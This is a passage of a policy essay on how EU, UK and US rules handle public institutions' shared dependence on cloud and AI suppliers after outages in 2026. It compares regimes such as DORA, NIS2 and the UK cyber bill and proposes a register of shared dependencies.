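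Neither list includes a company that mainly sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though Google and Microsoft supply AI. In January 2026, the Commons Treasury committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated. After the first four designations, the committee's chair said there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). From 18 March 2027, new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers should help British regulators find further candidates for designation.

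### Rules that cover hospitals and ministries

NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, applies through national laws to much more of the public sector, including hospitals and central government, as well as to cloud companies and data centres. These organisations must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. An outage can count as a significant incident even if nobody attacked the system. Fines for essential services can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and countries may set higher maximums.

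The NIS2 directive leaves out courts, parliaments and public bodies that work in law enforcement. A court's cloud supplier has duties under NIS2, but the court itself has none unless national law adds them. The directive does not name AI model providers. Some of their services might count as cloud computing, but the text does not settle this.

Britain's equivalent rules date from 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, exactly a year before the Microsoft outage. That version required organisations to report serious incidents within 24 hours and in more detail within 72, and set the highest ordinary fine at £17 million or 4 per cent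 of worldwide turnover.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Most of its duties will probably not take effect until around 2028 (Compliance Hub, 2026), because they depend on further regulations.

The bill would also require technology providers to notify customers about significant incidents. If that duty covers accidents as well as attacks, it could help customers in outages like London's in October 2026, when Google took more than five hours to identify the failed zone.

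The 2018 rules already cover NHS hospitals, but the bill as introduced did not add courts, police forces or ministries. A regulator could designate an AI company as a critical supplier because hospitals rely on it, but not because courts do. On 16 November, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to "widen the scope of cyber security regulation" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

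UK ministers have concentrated on threats other than accidental outages. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August they proposed powers that could stop essential services from buying from risky vendors. These powers would protect a hospital against a hostile supplier, but not against a programming error at a trusted supplier that every other hospital also uses.

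### American rules for buyers

The United States relies more on rules for the agencies that buy technology. Marcum, the former White House official who wrote about the outage for FedScoop, helped draft the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on buying AI. Under the guidance, agencies should avoid costly dependence on one vendor, partly by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere. Switching can still be slow, as it was for the Defense Department, which took about seven months to stop using Claude.

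Marcum also points to a gap in the SHARE IT Act, a 2024 law that requires agencies to share custom-written code with one another. The law excludes commercial products, including most office email software.

Federal law separately requires agencies to plan how to keep their information systems running. A 2017 directive from the Federal Emergency Management Agency required them to be able to resume essential functions within 12 hours and continue them for 30 days. An agency that needed email for such a function and simply waited for Microsoft to restore it in November 2026 would have missed the 12-hour limit by almost 12 hours.

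These rules apply to the executive branch, which includes the FBI but not Congress, the federal courts or local police. They include no fines for suppliers, so an agency has only the remedies in its contract with the supplier.

| Regime | Status in late November 2026 | Hospitals | Courts and police | Specialist AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | In force | No | No | None among the 19 suppliers |
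| UK critical third parties | In force | No | No | None among the nine suppliers |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Yes | Not unless national law adds them | Unclear |
| UK bill | Before Parliament | Yes, under the 2018 rules | Not as introduced | Only if they fit a covered category |
| US buying and continuity rules | In force | Federal ones | Federal police agencies only | Only through contracts |

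### The political response to the November outage

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told the US House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November that the handling of the aviation failure was "a great success" because more than 4,000 planes had landed without an incident (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed maintenance rather than an attack, but that should give little reassurance to institutions that share a supplier. Maintenance happens all the time, and losing email to an accident is as bad for a court as losing it to an attack.

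In Britain, the outage revived an argument about digital sovereignty, which the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, defines as a country's ability "to control and shape the technology it relies on". In June, the Commons had voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy for it, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

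When the Liberal Democrats again asked for a strategy after the outage, the minister, Ian Murray, cited £500 million for a sovereign AI fund, £1 billion for AI hardware and £2 billion for quantum technology. Breese reports that Murray accepted that relying on a few suppliers could create risks, and wanted to keep "access to the best technology" while building British capability. These investments might reduce dependence in the long run, but none would give a hospital a backup email system.

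IPPR's *Locked in* came out on 11 November, the day before the outage, and is mainly about losing access to technology. It notes that the United States has previously restricted access to the most advanced AI. One camp thinks Britain should accept its dependence and negotiate the best terms it can, while another thinks Britain can spread its reliance over more countries and build technology that others need. The report leans towards the second view but doubts that Britain could control a vital part of the supply chain alone. It recommends that Britain pool resources with other middle powers until together they are indispensable.

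An alliance of this kind might make the United States less willing to cut Britain off. It would not protect against software faults, which can stop a service even when the supplier and its government want it to work. Roa Powell, one of the report's three authors, told Breese after the outage that British policy had focused on AI and neglected older problems, especially in cloud computing.

### Several suppliers, open-source software or British ones

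Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, another think tank, proposed spreading critical services over at least a couple more cloud companies. He accepted that leaving Microsoft and Amazon at once would be impossible. The earlier example of ten institutions suggests that adding even a second independent supplier can greatly reduce joint failures, but the reduction depends heavily on which institutions use which supplier.

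If four neighbouring hospitals choose independently between two equally popular suppliers, there is a one-in-eight chance that they all choose the same one. If one supplier has 80 per cent of the market, the chance is 41 per cent. A national target for market shares could therefore leave some areas with a single supplier. To prevent this, somebody would have to coordinate the choices of hospitals that take one another's patients.

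France has developed La Suite, a set of open-source office tools for public servants. Powell argued for the French approach by saying that when Microsoft fails, "not everyone's on Microsoft". Open Rights Group's *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers* makes a broader case for open-source software and open standards as a way to reduce dependence on large companies.

Open-source software also lets several organisations run the same program on separate servers. An overload like Microsoft's would then stop only one of them, though a defective update could still stop them all if they installed it on the same day. Ministries would lose this advantage if they all used one central copy of La Suite.

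A British supplier would offer better protection against foreign sanctions, the danger that led the International Criminal Court to change its software. But it would not necessarily make institutions less likely to fail together, as South Korea's data centre fire showed. Breese points out that replacing one monopoly with another would leave services just as exposed to widespread outages. A government that wants both domestic ownership and variety therefore has to pay for at least two suppliers.

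It is also doubtful whether good enough substitutes exist. Powell said there was not necessarily a British product that would meet the public sector's needs. Less than £1 in every £6 the public sector spends with its biggest technology suppliers goes to British companies. According to the House of Lords Library, three American companies had almost two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2025, and the only non-American companies among the top eight were Chinese.

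That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace a large cloud company or a leading AI model, but it matters less for backups. A court's backup email system needs to receive a protection order request and show it to a judge, and many products that could never replace Microsoft 365 can do that.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which Onwurah chairs, proposed a way to create more substitutes. Its *Rewiring the state* (2026) describes the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers. The committee called for a "period of over-correction", with open standards and repeated competition for contracts, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Repeated competition would give smaller companies more chances, but it could also lead to more changes of supplier, each of which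 can cause faults.

### A register of shared dependencies

All these proposals would work better if governments knew which institutions depend on the same suppliers. DORA offers a model, since its supervisors chose critical suppliers by combining individual firms' registers of contracts. A public-sector version would also need to record backups, because an institution stops only if it loses both its main service and its backup. In this invented example, four neighbouring institutions have bought different AI products for urgent tasks.

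| Institution | AI product | Model | Cloud host | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Product 1 | X | A | Typists |
| Police force | Product 2 | X | B | Model Y on host B |
| Emergency call centre | Product 3 | Y | B | None |
| Hospital | Product 4 | Y | B | Model X on host A |

If host B fails, three of the four institutions lose their usual AI service, although the product names show no overlap. The hospital can switch to its backup, but the police and the call centre cannot do their urgent tasks. A fault in model X affects two institutions but stops neither. The register would show that the police should move their backup to host A and that the call centre needs a backup.

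Attackers could use a full register to identify the company whose failure would stop the most institutions, so the government would have to restrict access and publish only totals. It would also have to persuade departments to take part. City AM's *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*, an opinion article, supports a proposed dashboard of the government's cloud use but warns that departments "guard their independence fiercely" and that coordination becomes optional without central authority. South Korea, which has graded some 15,000 public systems by urgency, shows that a government can collect information on this scale, though it did so only after a disaster.

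### What the rules do not yet require

None of these regimes requires anyone to count how many public institutions would lose the same AI service at once, or how many of them could still do their urgent work. Financial regulators come closest, but their registers cover banks and insurers rather than public institutions.

The rules also do not generally require the maker of an AI product to tell a court or police force which model and cloud host it uses. Without that information, the court could not fill in its row of the register. A public body can ask for it in a contract, but a small one may have little bargaining power.

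The rules also include little about shortages. They do not require AI providers to reserve capacity for urgent public services, or require neighbouring institutions to practise for losing the same supplier on the same day.

Rules written for outages are even harder to apply to faults that make an AI model's answers worse. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a disruption to critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". An outage of a few hours would rarely qualify unless it caused another kind of serious harm, such as a death, and a month of slightly worse summaries might go unnoticed.

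More duties could reduce competition. If reports and tests cost a supplier £500,000 a year, Microsoft would be barely affected, but a small email company might leave the market and its customers might move to Microsoft. The British financial regime limits this danger by designating only a few suppliers. Rules for the public sector could do the same by reserving the heaviest duties for suppliers whose failure would stop many institutions, which again requires counting those institutions.
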